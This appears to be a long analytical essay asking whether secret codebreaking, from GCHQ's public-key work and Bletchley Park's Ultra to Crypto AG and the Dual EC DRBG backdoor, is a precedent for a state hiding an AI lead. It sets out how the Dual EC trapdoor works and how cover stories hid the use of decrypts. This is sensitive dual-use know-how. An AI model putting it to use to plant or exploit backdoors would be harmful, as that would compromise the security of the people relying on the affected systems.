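# Passive codebreaking and active AI: how far secret cryptanalysis is a precedent for a secret AI lead

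## The analogy and the objection to it

Governments have read their adversaries' encrypted messages for years while those adversaries went on trusting their ciphers. The argument by analogy is that a state could also hold an important lead in artificial intelligence (AI) without its rivals noticing. The objection is that codebreaking is passive and aims at one target, while an AI capability is active, general and visible in its effects, so whoever has one will tend to reveal it by using it.

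### Ciphers and models

A cipher uses a key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one. In Caesar's cipher, the sender shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and that number is the key. Interception means capturing a message in transit, from a radio signal or a cable, and an interceptor without the key gets only gibberish. Cryptanalysis means recovering the content of encrypted messages, or defeating other cryptographic protections, without being given the key. A message made readable this way is called a decrypt. The crudest method is to try every key. A key of *n* binary digits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra digit doubles the work. Cleverer attacks are shortcuts through that search, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, a 2013 essay on the US National Security Agency (NSA). An attack that needs 2³⁹ steps against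 a 56-bit key has in effect shortened the key by 17 bits. A secret breakthrough in codebreaking is a shortcut that the cipher's users don't know about, and their confidence in the cipher is poor evidence that no shortcut exists. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) recalls that the Vigenère cipher was reputed to be unbreakable for three centuries.

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which process information through many layers of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the network on huge amounts of text, images or practice problems and correcting its errors. The trained network is called a model, and the calculation used to train and run it is called compute. A frontier AI capability is something the most advanced general AI systems of the day can do and earlier ones could not. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that improves AI systems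 or makes them cheaper to build or run.

Internal deployment means running a model inside the organisation that built it, without giving outsiders access. Developers routinely use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them, according to Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, also by Acharya and Delaney, gives the example of OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition.

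### Why people reach for codebreaking

A mathematical shortcut for breaking a code can be written on a few pages and known to only a few people. It can shape a war while the enemy, unaware that the code is broken, keeps transmitting. People who worry about a secret AI lead see the same possibility in algorithmic insights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that these insights could let a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources, and that companies increasingly leave them unpublished. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. If he is right, a rival who only counts chips could miss the decisive advance. But he also complained that a foreign agent could pick up such breakthroughs at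 San Francisco parties, so by his own account companies were failing to keep their most valuable ideas secret.

Codebreaking has also required more than intellectual advances. Bletchley Park, the British wartime centre that produced the decrypts known as Ultra, needed specialised machines, manufacturing lines, reliable power and a large trained workforce. Laird (2026), in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, counts this industrial side among several resemblances to AI, and warns against believing that a single secret capability can win a war. The NSA was also a large organisation in 2013. Schneier cites a leaked budget summary that put the US cryptologic programme at 35,000 people and $11 billion a year, including $440 million for research and technology. Codebreaking has therefore had a physical footprint too, although an observer could learn little from the sites about which ciphers had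 been broken.

Others compare AI to the atomic bomb and expect a quite different outcome. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos.

### A secret idea: public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The clearest case of a secret idea in this field comes from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Between about 1969 and 1974, three of its employees worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ disclosed the work in December 1997.

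James Ellis, who began the work, describes it in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. The armed forces of the 1960s were struggling to manage large amounts of key material, and everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that a receiver needs some secret that an interceptor lacks. A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the receiver of a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it, having generated it. This works because the receiver takes part in the encryption, and Ellis wondered whether ordinary encipherment could work the same way. In bed one night, he proved within a few minutes that it could in principle.

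His report of January 1970 describes a scheme with three enormous hypothetical look-up tables, which the interceptor may also have. The receiver picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*. The sender looks up *x* and the message *p* in the second table and sends back the result, *z*. The receiver looks up *z* and *k* in the third table to get *p*. If the numbers are large enough and the first two tables random enough, nobody can recover *p* without *k*. Tables of that size were impossible to build, so the scheme showed only that a practical method might exist.

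Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends their product *N*. The sender raises the message *M* to the power *N* and sends the remainder after division by *N*. With the small primes 3 and 5, *N* is 15, and the message 2 becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. The receiver can use the two primes to turn 8 back into 2, but anyone who knows only *N* must first factor it, and nobody has published a practical way to do that for very large numbers on ordinary computers. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, the system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1977.

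Malcolm Williamson added a different scheme in January 1974 and later a simpler one for agreeing on a key in public. Both parties know a base *x* and a modulus *q*. One sends *x*ᵃ and the other *x*ᵇ, each reduced modulo *q*. Both can then compute *x*ᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper cannot feasibly do so. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published essentially the same method in November 1976.

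GCHQ kept its work on public key cryptography secret long after it had lost its lead. Ellis's proof came about six years before the public proposal, and Cocks was nearly three and a half years ahead of RSA. Williamson's written report on key agreement is dated August 1976, three months before the Stanford paper, though Ellis says Williamson had the idea much earlier. From 1976 on, anyone could read the central idea in the open literature, and for the next 21 years GCHQ was hiding little more than the fact that it had got there first. Few people doubt GCHQ's claim. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted that the inventions ran in parallel, and The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ has since published Ellis's original papers.

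However, this was an idea for making ciphers, and it let nobody read anyone else's messages. The three men worked in the part of GCHQ whose main job was to supply secure codes to the British government and armed forces. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that they found the mathematics without understanding what it was for. He reasons that keys in a military hierarchy travel down the chain of command and soldiers have little need to write securely to strangers, so the three men never thought of digital signatures. His further claim that they did not see the idea as a solution to key management is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which starts from that problem. Schneier is more convincing about use, writing that the first military device with public-key cryptography did not appear until the 1980s. An unused idea produces no effects for outsiders to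 notice. The GCHQ case therefore supports the analogy on one point, that a handful of people can hold a very important idea for several years undetected, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have benefited from it undetected.

Wired asked Gilbert Herrera, the NSA's director of research, whether an intelligence agency could have done the same with large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. His answer was mainly about data that the agency could not use. Taken alone, this proves little, because an official protecting a secret programme might say the same. But it points to an obstacle that Cocks never faced. He needed a piece of number theory, whereas a language model needs an immense body of text as well as the idea for how to train on it. Herrera's other public remarks fit this account. In The Record's *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech* (2023),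 he described his directorate as the agency's eyes and ears on academic and industrial research, tasked with preventing technological surprise, and said AI was developing much faster than he had ever expected.

### How far ahead were the agencies?

In the 1970s, Hellman's colleagues told him that cryptography was a waste of time. The NSA had a massive budget and decades of work behind it, they said, so he would find nothing new, and the agency would classify it if he did. Hellman told this story at a 2010 panel, according to *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (Waters 2010). His colleagues were wrong about what an outsider could do. According to an internal NSA history quoted in *Keeping Secrets* (Stanford Magazine, 2014), the agency regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified even though Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material. The NSA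 had also reviewed and approved the grant that led to RSA, because the proposal was worded so generally that nobody saw the threat. A bill to restrict cryptographic research then failed, and a voluntary system of prepublication review collapsed after about a decade.

Brian Snow, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, told the same 2010 panel that the agency was still ahead by "a small handful of years, on average". Its staff read what academics publish and publish nothing in return. Snow said the gap had been huge in the 1980s (Pickens, *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*). Shamir disagreed. He had gone through hundreds of titles from declassified NSA journals and found no research on public-key cryptography, which suggested to him that the agency had been far behind. Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel do not always use the same terms. GCHQ called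 the idea "non-secret encryption", so a search by title can miss a real discovery, but this does not show that the NSA had made one.

The evidence is fragmentary. Blaze (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, contrasts the resistance of the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) to differential cryptanalysis, a technique that academics found only years later, with the NSA's blunders in other designs. He also describes a 1989 NSA paper that presents a debate over sharing cryptologic technology with other countries. Both sides accept that public expertise is growing fast, and the side against sharing relies on the gap between what outsiders know in theory and what people deploy. That paper deserves more weight than the public boasts, since its author was writing for colleagues. In the same mailing-list discussion, Leichter (2008) describes a specialist in algebraic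 geometry who joined the NSA around 1975, years before outsiders saw a cryptographic use for that field. This anecdote is suggestive but weaker evidence, because nobody outside the agency knows what the man worked on.

A secret lead in the mathematics of codebreaking does not necessarily let an agency read more messages. In 2013 Schneier thought it very probable that the NSA had techniques unknown to academics, but he doubted that it could read ordinary encrypted traffic. Trying every key was then feasible only for keys shorter than about 80 bits, and modern ciphers used at least 128, so a useful attack had to reduce the search by at least 48 bits. It also had to work with very little known plaintext, whereas the best published attack on DES needed 70 terabytes. He was less sure about public-key systems, where no theory limits how much the mathematical techniques can improve.

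This evidence fits a modest, shrinking lead better than a large, permanent one. Still, people who had spent their careers in the field could not settle the question from outside, which supports the analogy.

### Three premises in the objection

The objection runs together three contrasts that can hold or fail separately.

An act is passive if it only receives and processes information, sending nothing to the target, and active if it changes something that the target or a third party could observe. Copying a radio signal that would have been sent anyway, as a codebreaker does, is passive. A model that breaks into a network or bargains with a supplier is acting on someone else, so its use is active.

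The contrast between silent and visible is about an act's effects. A trace is any observable sign from which an outsider could infer that a capability exists or that someone has used it. According to the objection, decrypts leave no trace, while others can see the code, inventions and profits that an advanced AI system produces. But passive codebreaking can have visible effects, as when a navy moves its convoys because of a decrypt, and a hostile program can be active in a computer for years without being seen.

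The remaining contrast is that a broken cipher exposes only the people who use it, while a general AI system is useful to many departments at once. Only a few officials need to know about the broken cipher. An AI system used across departments has more users who could talk and more places where its effects could show. Laird adds that states and firms want the economic gains from broad deployment even as they try to protect particular advantages. But a general system can still be used passively, since one model could translate intercepts and search satellite photographs without sending anything to anyone. Cryptanalysis can also be broad, because an attack on a widely used public-key system would expose users in every country that relied on it.

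### Four secrets

The phrase "secret capability" also covers four secrets: that the capability exists, how it works, that someone is using it, and how far it reaches. One can stay secret after another becomes known.

When the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, called undisclosed models a loophole in national security policy in 2026, it meant models whose existence is secret. Often, though, a model's existence is public and only the method of building it is secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models' names were public, but nobody could learn from them how to build the models.

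Codebreakers most need to hide which ciphers they can break and which messages they are reading. A government can know that its rivals employ codebreakers and still trust its own cipher, but it changes the cipher when it learns that they are reading it. In the 2013 budget document, James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote of investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities", which suggested that some capability existed but didn't reveal which ciphers were at risk. The corresponding case in AI is a company or state that everyone knows has a strong model, but whose rivals underestimate what the model can do.

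The objection applies most directly to use, and to existence and reach only so far as outsiders can infer them from effects. It applies much less to method, because a rival may see that a system works and still not know how to copy it. GCHQ kept existence and method hidden for several years while making almost no use of what it had.

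## How reading an enemy's messages stays hidden, and how acting on them does not

Unlike GCHQ with its public-key cryptography, Bletchley Park used its secret every day during the war and still kept it. The public did not learn of Ultra until the 1970s, when former codebreakers began to write about it, according to an article from the US National Archives. Most of the work was passive, and commanders took great care to disguise the active part.

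### One message, from transmitter to target

Early one morning during the campaign in western Europe, an American tactical air command received a decrypt that placed a strong concentration of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. A US Army summary, compiled after the German surrender and kept in the NSA's records, describes the incident. It does not name the cipher, but a message enciphered on Enigma, the Germans' electro-mechanical cipher machine, would have travelled as follows.

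The German operator set his machine to the day's key. On the army and air force version, he fitted three rotors from a set of five, turned them to their starting positions and swapped ten pairs of letters with cables on a plugboard. This gave about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. When he pressed a letter, a lamp showed its substitute and the rotors moved, so the same letter came out differently the next time. A radio operator then sent the enciphered message in Morse. Both men knew the enemy could hear the signal, but they trusted the cipher to keep the message unreadable.

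British listening stations wrote down the letters of German radio messages. Their receivers, hundreds of miles away, sent nothing back, so the Germans could not tell which messages the British had caught.

At Bletchley Park the codebreakers often began with a crib, a stretch of plaintext they could guess, such as the stock opening of a routine report. Because Enigma never turned a letter into itself, they could slide the crib along the intercepted text and rule out every position where a letter matched. A machine called the bombe then ran through the rotor positions and rejected those that contradicted the crib. Once they had the day's key, the staff could read other messages on that key as soon as they came in. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, says in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that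 the Enigma keys changed at midnight and Bletchley had solved the highest-priority ones by breakfast.

A sender could not tell whether Bletchley had read his message, and the chance that it had was roughly even. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that in March 1944 Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 messages, excluding naval Enigma, and solved the keys for more than half of them. The share was 62% for the air force and 30% for the army. Hinsley's recollection that Bletchley read nearly every key in use seems too optimistic given these figures.

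Capturing key material could have alerted the enemy to the codebreaking. Hinsley said that, except for the air force keys, the British had to capture this material before the bombes could break in, and he helped to arrange captures with the navy. Survivors of a captured ship could have reported the loss.

Staff in Hut 3, the section that handled German army and air force decrypts, repaired letters garbled in reception, translated the German and added explanations such as map references. The sender could not observe any of this work.

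Hut 3 then radioed the text to a Special Liaison Unit, a small and mostly British team attached to the commander's headquarters. Sending it by radio risked exposing the secret if the Germans could read the Allies' own ciphers. By Hinsley's account, they read a British naval cipher used for convoys until the end of 1942, and for part of that year they also read the cipher of the US military attaché in Cairo. At army headquarters the liaison teams used one-time pads, sheets of random key that an operator uses once and destroys. Pads were safer than a cipher machine, but a team using them could handle no more than a third of the traffic. An officer signed for each message, and he or the liaison team destroyed it after use.

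The air command's chief of staff and intelligence officer first ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods near Marburg. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and a squadron of fighter-bombers already in the vicinity attacked. By the end of the day the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles. If the Allied ciphers held, the sender could not have noticed anything until the reconnaissance flight, and even then he could have noticed only an enemy aircraft overhead followed by a raid.

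### What listening alone provides

A codebreaker can tell from the plaintext whether a method has worked. Of the 25 possible shifts in Caesar's cipher, only one will turn a long message into readable text. Likewise, only the right Enigma key turns a message into readable German. Bletchley could therefore confirm its success without testing anything on the enemy, whereas the maker of a new jamming device has to switch it on to see whether it works. A readable message may still be false, because the sender may be mistaken or lying. It can also contain a code word whose meaning stays obscure, which is why American codebreakers before the battle of Midway used a false report about water to provoke the Japanese into revealing what one meant.

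Decrypts also showed the results of earlier actions. After Allied aircraft attacked German battle headquarters behind the Siegfried Line, German signals reported the damage. Bletchley also read the Enigma traffic of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, so the British could monitor how the Abwehr reacted to false reports from spies they had caught and turned. In principle, the same traffic could have revealed any German doubts about Enigma.

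An agency can also record messages it cannot yet read and wait for a better method, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". In 1943 the US Army began work on Soviet telegrams, some of them already several years old. The Soviets had made the mistake of reusing some pages of their one-time pads. American codebreakers read the first substantial passages in 1946, and the project, later called Venona, kept producing decrypts of wartime messages until 1980. Today the worry is about public-key systems such as RSA, because a large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers on which their security depends. Switching to a stronger cipher protects only future messages, not those an adversary has already copied.

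How much a message is worth when read late depends on what it contains. Enigma mostly carried orders and reports about that day or the next, and Hinsley thought a week's delay made them useless. The German high command's teleprinter cipher, which Bletchley called Fish, carried long-term estimates and debates between headquarters. Bletchley usually read these about a week late, but they were still valuable. Agents' names and weapon designs can stay valuable for decades.

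### Why somebody has to act

None of this would have hurt Germany if no one had acted on the decrypts. A decrypt is worth little until someone uses it, which is the main reply to the objection that codebreaking is passive while AI is active. That objection compares collecting intelligence through codebreaking with using an AI's capabilities.

Bletchley's early history supports this reply. An earlier lecture, Hinsley's *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), describes how the British read a heavy volume of decrypts during the Norwegian campaign and the last phase of the battle in France in 1940, but could not use them because they lacked secure procedures for getting them to commanders. A year later they could act on what they read. They broke the naval Enigma in June 1941 and routed convoys away from the waiting U-boats, and sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month in the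 four months to the end of June to an average of 120,000 in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships. Some of the fall came from Germany's transfer of 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean, but he links that to Ultra too, because it had helped the British sink Axis shipping there. German commanders could see that their ships were sinking and that their growing U-boat fleet was finding fewer convoys.

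The congressional committee on Pearl Harbor complained that American officials had guarded their source too closely, treating the fact that they were reading Japanese codes as more important than the information they got from them. Many policymakers in Washington therefore never saw the most relevant intelligence about Japan. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a declassified review for the US Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), quotes this criticism at length.

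Some valuable actions based on decrypted messages, however, leave the enemy almost nothing to see. In Normandy, a captured German pilot said his unit flew from near a town called Essay. An American air wing had heard only of an airfield called Lessay and recommended bombing it at once. An officer with access to Ultra knew that the Germans had trenched and ploughed up Lessay, and that a fighter unit was using Essay and another field nearby. He could stop the pointless raid without giving the enemy any clue. American officers who handled Ultra in the field thought it more valuable as a check on other intelligence than as a separate source of targets. Much of its benefit came from better judgement of prisoners' statements and agents' reports, which an enemy would have found very hard to notice.

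### Rules and cover

The War Department (1943) in Washington accepted the British rules for Ultra when it agreed to share the work on Axis military ciphers. The rules made each commander-in-chief personally responsible for the secret, because a mistake on one front would deprive the Allies of the source on every front. They included the principle that "a momentary tactical advantage is not sufficient ground for taking any risk." No one could attack a specific target revealed by Ultra unless reconnaissance aircraft or troops had also looked for it. Commanders had to leave the precise time, date and place of an enemy operation out of the orders they passed down, in case the Germans captured or intercepted those orders. Pilots, who might be captured, could receive only details that the Allies might have learned by other means.

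The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) extended similar rules to the Pacific and Asia. Any action based on Ultra had to be "camouflaged" so that it could not by itself lead the enemy to the source.

The Allies used different methods to hide that an attack was based on decrypts. In the Mediterranean, Hinsley said, a British aircraft or submarine had to sight every Axis supply ship before an attack. The crew did not know they had been put in the ship's path, and they sent a sighting signal that the enemy would intercept. By his account, the Germans and Italians concluded that the British had 400 submarines when they had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta when they had three aircraft. Hinsley gave these round numbers in a talk half a century later, so they deserve some caution, but the procedure matches the written rules. In March 1945 a decrypt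 revealed that two factories were making all the medium field howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed both within hours and bombed two or more similar targets nearby as cover.

A reconnaissance flight could not explain why convoys kept missing the U-boats, so the British spread the idea that they had miraculous radar. Captured British pilots talked about it when the Germans questioned them, and the British let captured U-boat men write home about it. The US Navy gave its anti-submarine commanders positions taken from decrypts and said they came from bearings on the U-boats' radio signals.

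Disguising the source of intelligence could also backfire. Early in the war the British passed off high-grade decrypts as reports from secret agents. According to USCIB, some officials guessed the truth and used the information carelessly, while others threw the reports away because they thought untrustworthy agents had invented them.

The review concluded that the rules had protected the source while allowing the fullest use of it. The officers who enforced the rules were less confident. In their summary in the NSA records, they called perfect security "an impossibility" and wrote that commanders were strongly tempted to act on Ultra without cover because they would be held responsible for failure in battle.

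Some stories about the sacrifices made to protect Ultra are unreliable. F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised the liaison units, claimed in *The Ultra Secret* that Churchill knew from a decrypt that the Luftwaffe would bomb Coventry in November 1940 and left the city unwarned to protect the source. Historians who later checked the records found no decrypt that identified Coventry in time, and Hinsley rejected claims that Ultra was of any value during the Blitz. *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* recommends Winterbotham's book on how the Allies distributed and protected Ultra, but warns that it contains the errors to be expected in a book written almost entirely from memory.

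### The Zimmermann telegram and the death of Yamamoto

A cover story is hardest to arrange when the decrypt itself must be shown to someone. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war, with help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. His telegram went first to the German embassy in Washington, over an American diplomatic cable that the Germans had permission to use. Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking section, intercepted it and soon read part of it. To influence the Americans, Britain had to show them the text, which could reveal to Berlin that its code was broken and to Washington that Britain was tapping an American cable.

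The director of naval intelligence, Reginald Hall, reasoned that the embassy must have forwarded the message to Mexico by commercial telegraph. In February a British agent in Mexico City obtained this second copy, which the embassy had sent in an older code that Room 40 could read much more fully. The copy had a different date and heading, so anyone in Berlin who compared the published text with the files would look for a leak in Washington or Mexico. American newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March, and two days later Zimmermann admitted it was genuine. Berlin then questioned its minister in Mexico about how his staff had handled the message, and Room 40 read that exchange too.

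According to older accounts, the telegram left Germany by two or three routes, but later research supports only the American cable. Accounts of how the agent got his copy also differ and rest largely on recollection. Historians disagree about how much the telegram mattered to the American declaration of war in April, because Germany had already resumed unrestricted submarine warfare. It is clearer how Britain kept its codebreaking secret while making very public use of a decrypt. It obtained the same text from a place where a thief could have found it.

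The Americans took a bolder risk in April 1943. They decrypted the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, who was about to inspect bases in the Solomon Islands. On 18 April, 16 fighters from Guadalcanal flew about 400 miles low over the sea, met his aircraft near Bougainville almost to the minute and shot it down. According to the cover story, coastwatchers, the Allied observers hidden on the islands, had seen him board. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, approved the attack. Popular accounts often say President Roosevelt ordered it, but no written order from him has come to light. To kill one man, the Americans had risked losing a source of intelligence on a whole fleet. They were fortunate that the Japanese navy failed to draw the obvious conclusion that its main code had been broken, and did not abandon it.

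### How fast should suspicion grow?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what cover can achieve. Suppose that an enemy starts with a 1% belief that its cipher is broken, which is odds of 1 to 99. When its submarines hunt a convoy, the convoy makes a lucky-looking escape with probability 0.5 if the cipher is broken and 0.3 if it is sound. By Bayes' rule, each escape multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. After nine escapes the odds are

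(1/99) × (0.5/0.3)⁹ ≈ 1

and the enemy's belief has reached about 50%. Now suppose that the enemy accepts a cover story about wonderful radar, so that an escape seems quite likely even with a sound cipher. The 0.3 rises to 0.45, each escape multiplies the odds by only 1.11, and it takes about 44 escapes to bring belief to 50%.

These calculations count only the convoys that escaped. A careful enemy would also count the convoys it caught, each of which lowers its suspicion. When the cipher is broken, half the convoys escape. At that rate, the enemy would think a break 50% likely after about 53 hunts without the cover story and after more than 900 with it.

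One surprising event can be stronger evidence of a broken cipher than many ordinary ones. If fighters would intercept an admiral's aircraft on 1 in 1,000 such flights by chance, but on half of them with a broken cipher, a single interception raises the enemy's estimate that its cipher is broken from 1% to about 83%. This is why an operation like the one against Yamamoto needs a very good cover story.

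The calculation assumes that the events are independent and that the enemy updates its belief after each one. Neither assumption held for real enemies. One cause could produce a whole run of escapes, and investigators who were sure of their cipher dismissed rather obvious signs that it had been broken. *Search for Security* found that the German navy did this, blaming agents and radar instead. The Germans also had more direct evidence. Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, describes evidence they found in 1939, including actual decrypts, that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma. In August 1943 the U-boat command logged a warning from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma signals, but Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) reports that little came of it. The Allies' success therefore owed something to German overconfidence as well as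 to Allied discipline, and a state planning to hide an AI lead today could not count on its rival being as overconfident.

The contrast between passive and active still matters because codebreakers have more control over when they risk exposure. They can collect messages, check their results and build up knowledge before outsiders can notice. Their government can then choose when to act visibly, and how often. It can let a small target go, wait until a reconnaissance flight could plausibly explain an attack, or save the source for a decisive battle, a choice that the political scientist Robert Axelrod later modelled. This freedom shrinks when the need is urgent. Britain could not sacrifice its convoys for months to hide its codebreaking. The objection is still right that an AI capability useful only when it acts on others has a real disadvantage, since its holder has no long silent period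 in which to benefit from it. But acting on a decrypt also leaves traces, so a fair comparison looks at the effects of using each capability and how easily its holder can explain them away.

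## Codebreaking that leaves traces

Some codebreakers tricked the enemy into sending useful messages instead of waiting for them, others sold the enemy rigged cipher machines, and one group forged a signature. These methods affected the target before anyone had acted on a decrypt, and sometimes they left the target enough evidence to work out what was happening.

### Eavesdroppers and attackers

Cryptographers classify attacks by what the attacker does to the traffic. A passive attacker, or eavesdropper, copies messages without changing them, while an active attacker alters messages, inserts new ones or forges them in someone else's name. *Confidentiality Threat Model* (Barnes, 2015) calls an attack passive if it accesses a flow of data without modifying it, however much effort that takes, and adds that some passive attacks still involve modifying devices. By this definition, a spy who breaks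 into a telephone exchange to fit a tap is a passive attacker, even though an engineer may later find the tap.

Attacks also differ in the text they need. Bletchley's cribs were guesses at what a message already said. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker gets the target to encipher words the attacker has picked, which requires influencing the target.

Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, considers the difference between active and passive attacks from the defender's side in *Counter-Cryptanalysis* (2013). An active attack that feeds carefully made inputs into a cipher or similar system may leave anomalies that a defender can look for. Stevens concedes that detecting passive attacks on encryption might seem impossible.

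### Making the enemy talk

In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers at Pearl Harbor could read parts of Japan's main naval code. The messages pointed to a large attack on a place the Japanese called AF. Joseph Rochefort, who led the team, believed AF was Midway, an atoll with an American base, but some officers in Washington disagreed. More decrypts of the same kind would not have settled the matter, because AF was itself a code word and still appeared as AF after a message was decrypted.

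The team therefore told Midway by undersea telegraph cable, which the Japanese could not overhear, to report by radio that its water-distilling plant had broken down. Within about two days the team read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. American carriers were waiting when the attack came in June, and Japan lost four carriers.

The Japanese had received the false report, so this was active use by any definition. The report was plausible because machinery breaks down, and nothing in it hinted at an interest in AF, though the Japanese could have asked why a base would announce such a weakness in plain language.

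In a more conspicuous operation, the Royal Air Force laid mines at chosen spots so that the Germans would send warnings, and later all-clear messages, with map references that Bletchley could predict. The Germans often sent the same warning in a simpler dockyard cipher as well as in Enigma. Once Bletchley solved the dockyard version, it had a crib for the Enigma one. The Germans noticed the mines, but both sides laid mines all the time, so they had no reason to suspect that these were meant to prompt messages. The British therefore didn't need to invent a cover story like those that protected Ultra.

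### Rigged machines and a rigged standard

An agency can also tamper with a cipher before the target buys it. The agency can then read the target's messages passively, and any trace of the tampering is in the product or in what the people who made it know.

In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The Washington Post and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed this in February 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history. With help from the NSA, designers gave the machines algorithms whose output looked secure to customers but which the agencies could break.

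Several people noticed signs of the weakness long before 2020. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at the company, went to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently fixed the weakness on his own initiative. The NSA found that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic, and the company dismissed him in 1977. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War. A company cryptologist who was in on the secret flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old speech scrambler, and the Argentines kept buying the company's machines. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He had known nothing about the rigging, but after his release he began asking questions in public. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines, though the company's ownership stayed secret for another 25 years.

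Dual EC DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, had a weakness hidden in a published document. The US standards agency, NIST, adopted the method in 2006. Encryption needs unpredictable numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict them can often read the traffic. The cr.yp.to blog's *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022) describes the flaw. Its author was suing the US government and is hostile to the NSA, but anyone can check the mathematics.

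The standard includes two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but working out which number somebody multiplied by is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of the point *sQ*, and it uses the point *sP* to make its next secret number. Whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have picked them so that *P* = *dQ* for some number *d* that only he knows. Then

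*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

and he can turn one output into the next secret number, and so predict everything that follows. The generator leaves out 16 binary digits of each output, so he has to try 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

In 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed that the output of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG was detectably biased. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that whoever generated its constants *P* and *Q* could hold a secret key, though they could not show that anyone did. Bruce Schneier advised people to avoid the generator, but most cryptographers did not take the threat seriously. In a 2008 talk, Shumow himself called exploitation "possible but improbable", partly because he thought the risk of getting caught would deter the NSA, but the agency had probably already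 taken that risk. In 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

A suitable *d* always exists, but even now no outsider can prove from *P* and *Q* alone that anyone knows it. The same difficulty helped an intruder at Juniper, a maker of network equipment that used Dual EC with its own *Q*. The intruder replaced Juniper's *Q*, and a programmer reviewing the code would have seen one random-looking number in place of another. Juniper announced the discovery in December 2015, about three years after the change.

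Quiet sabotage also provokes less resistance than an open ban. *Surreptitious surveillance* (2025), a cr.yp.to blog post written as a satirical course for a new dictator, contrasts the two. When an NSA employee warned a publisher in 1977 that cryptography papers might break export law, the New York Times soon reported complaints of harassment. Dual EC met little resistance before 2013, and companies built it into their products. In December 2013, Reuters reported that one of these companies, RSA Security, had made it the default in a software library under a secret $10 million contract with the NSA.

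### A secret defence in a public table

The NSA was also involved in designing DES, the public cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data, and in this case secret knowledge made the cipher stronger.

The central part of DES is a set of eight look-up tables, the S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The government published the tables but not the reasons for the numbers in them. Coppersmith, a member of the IBM design team, eventually gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team knew by 1974 about what cryptographers now call differential cryptanalysis.

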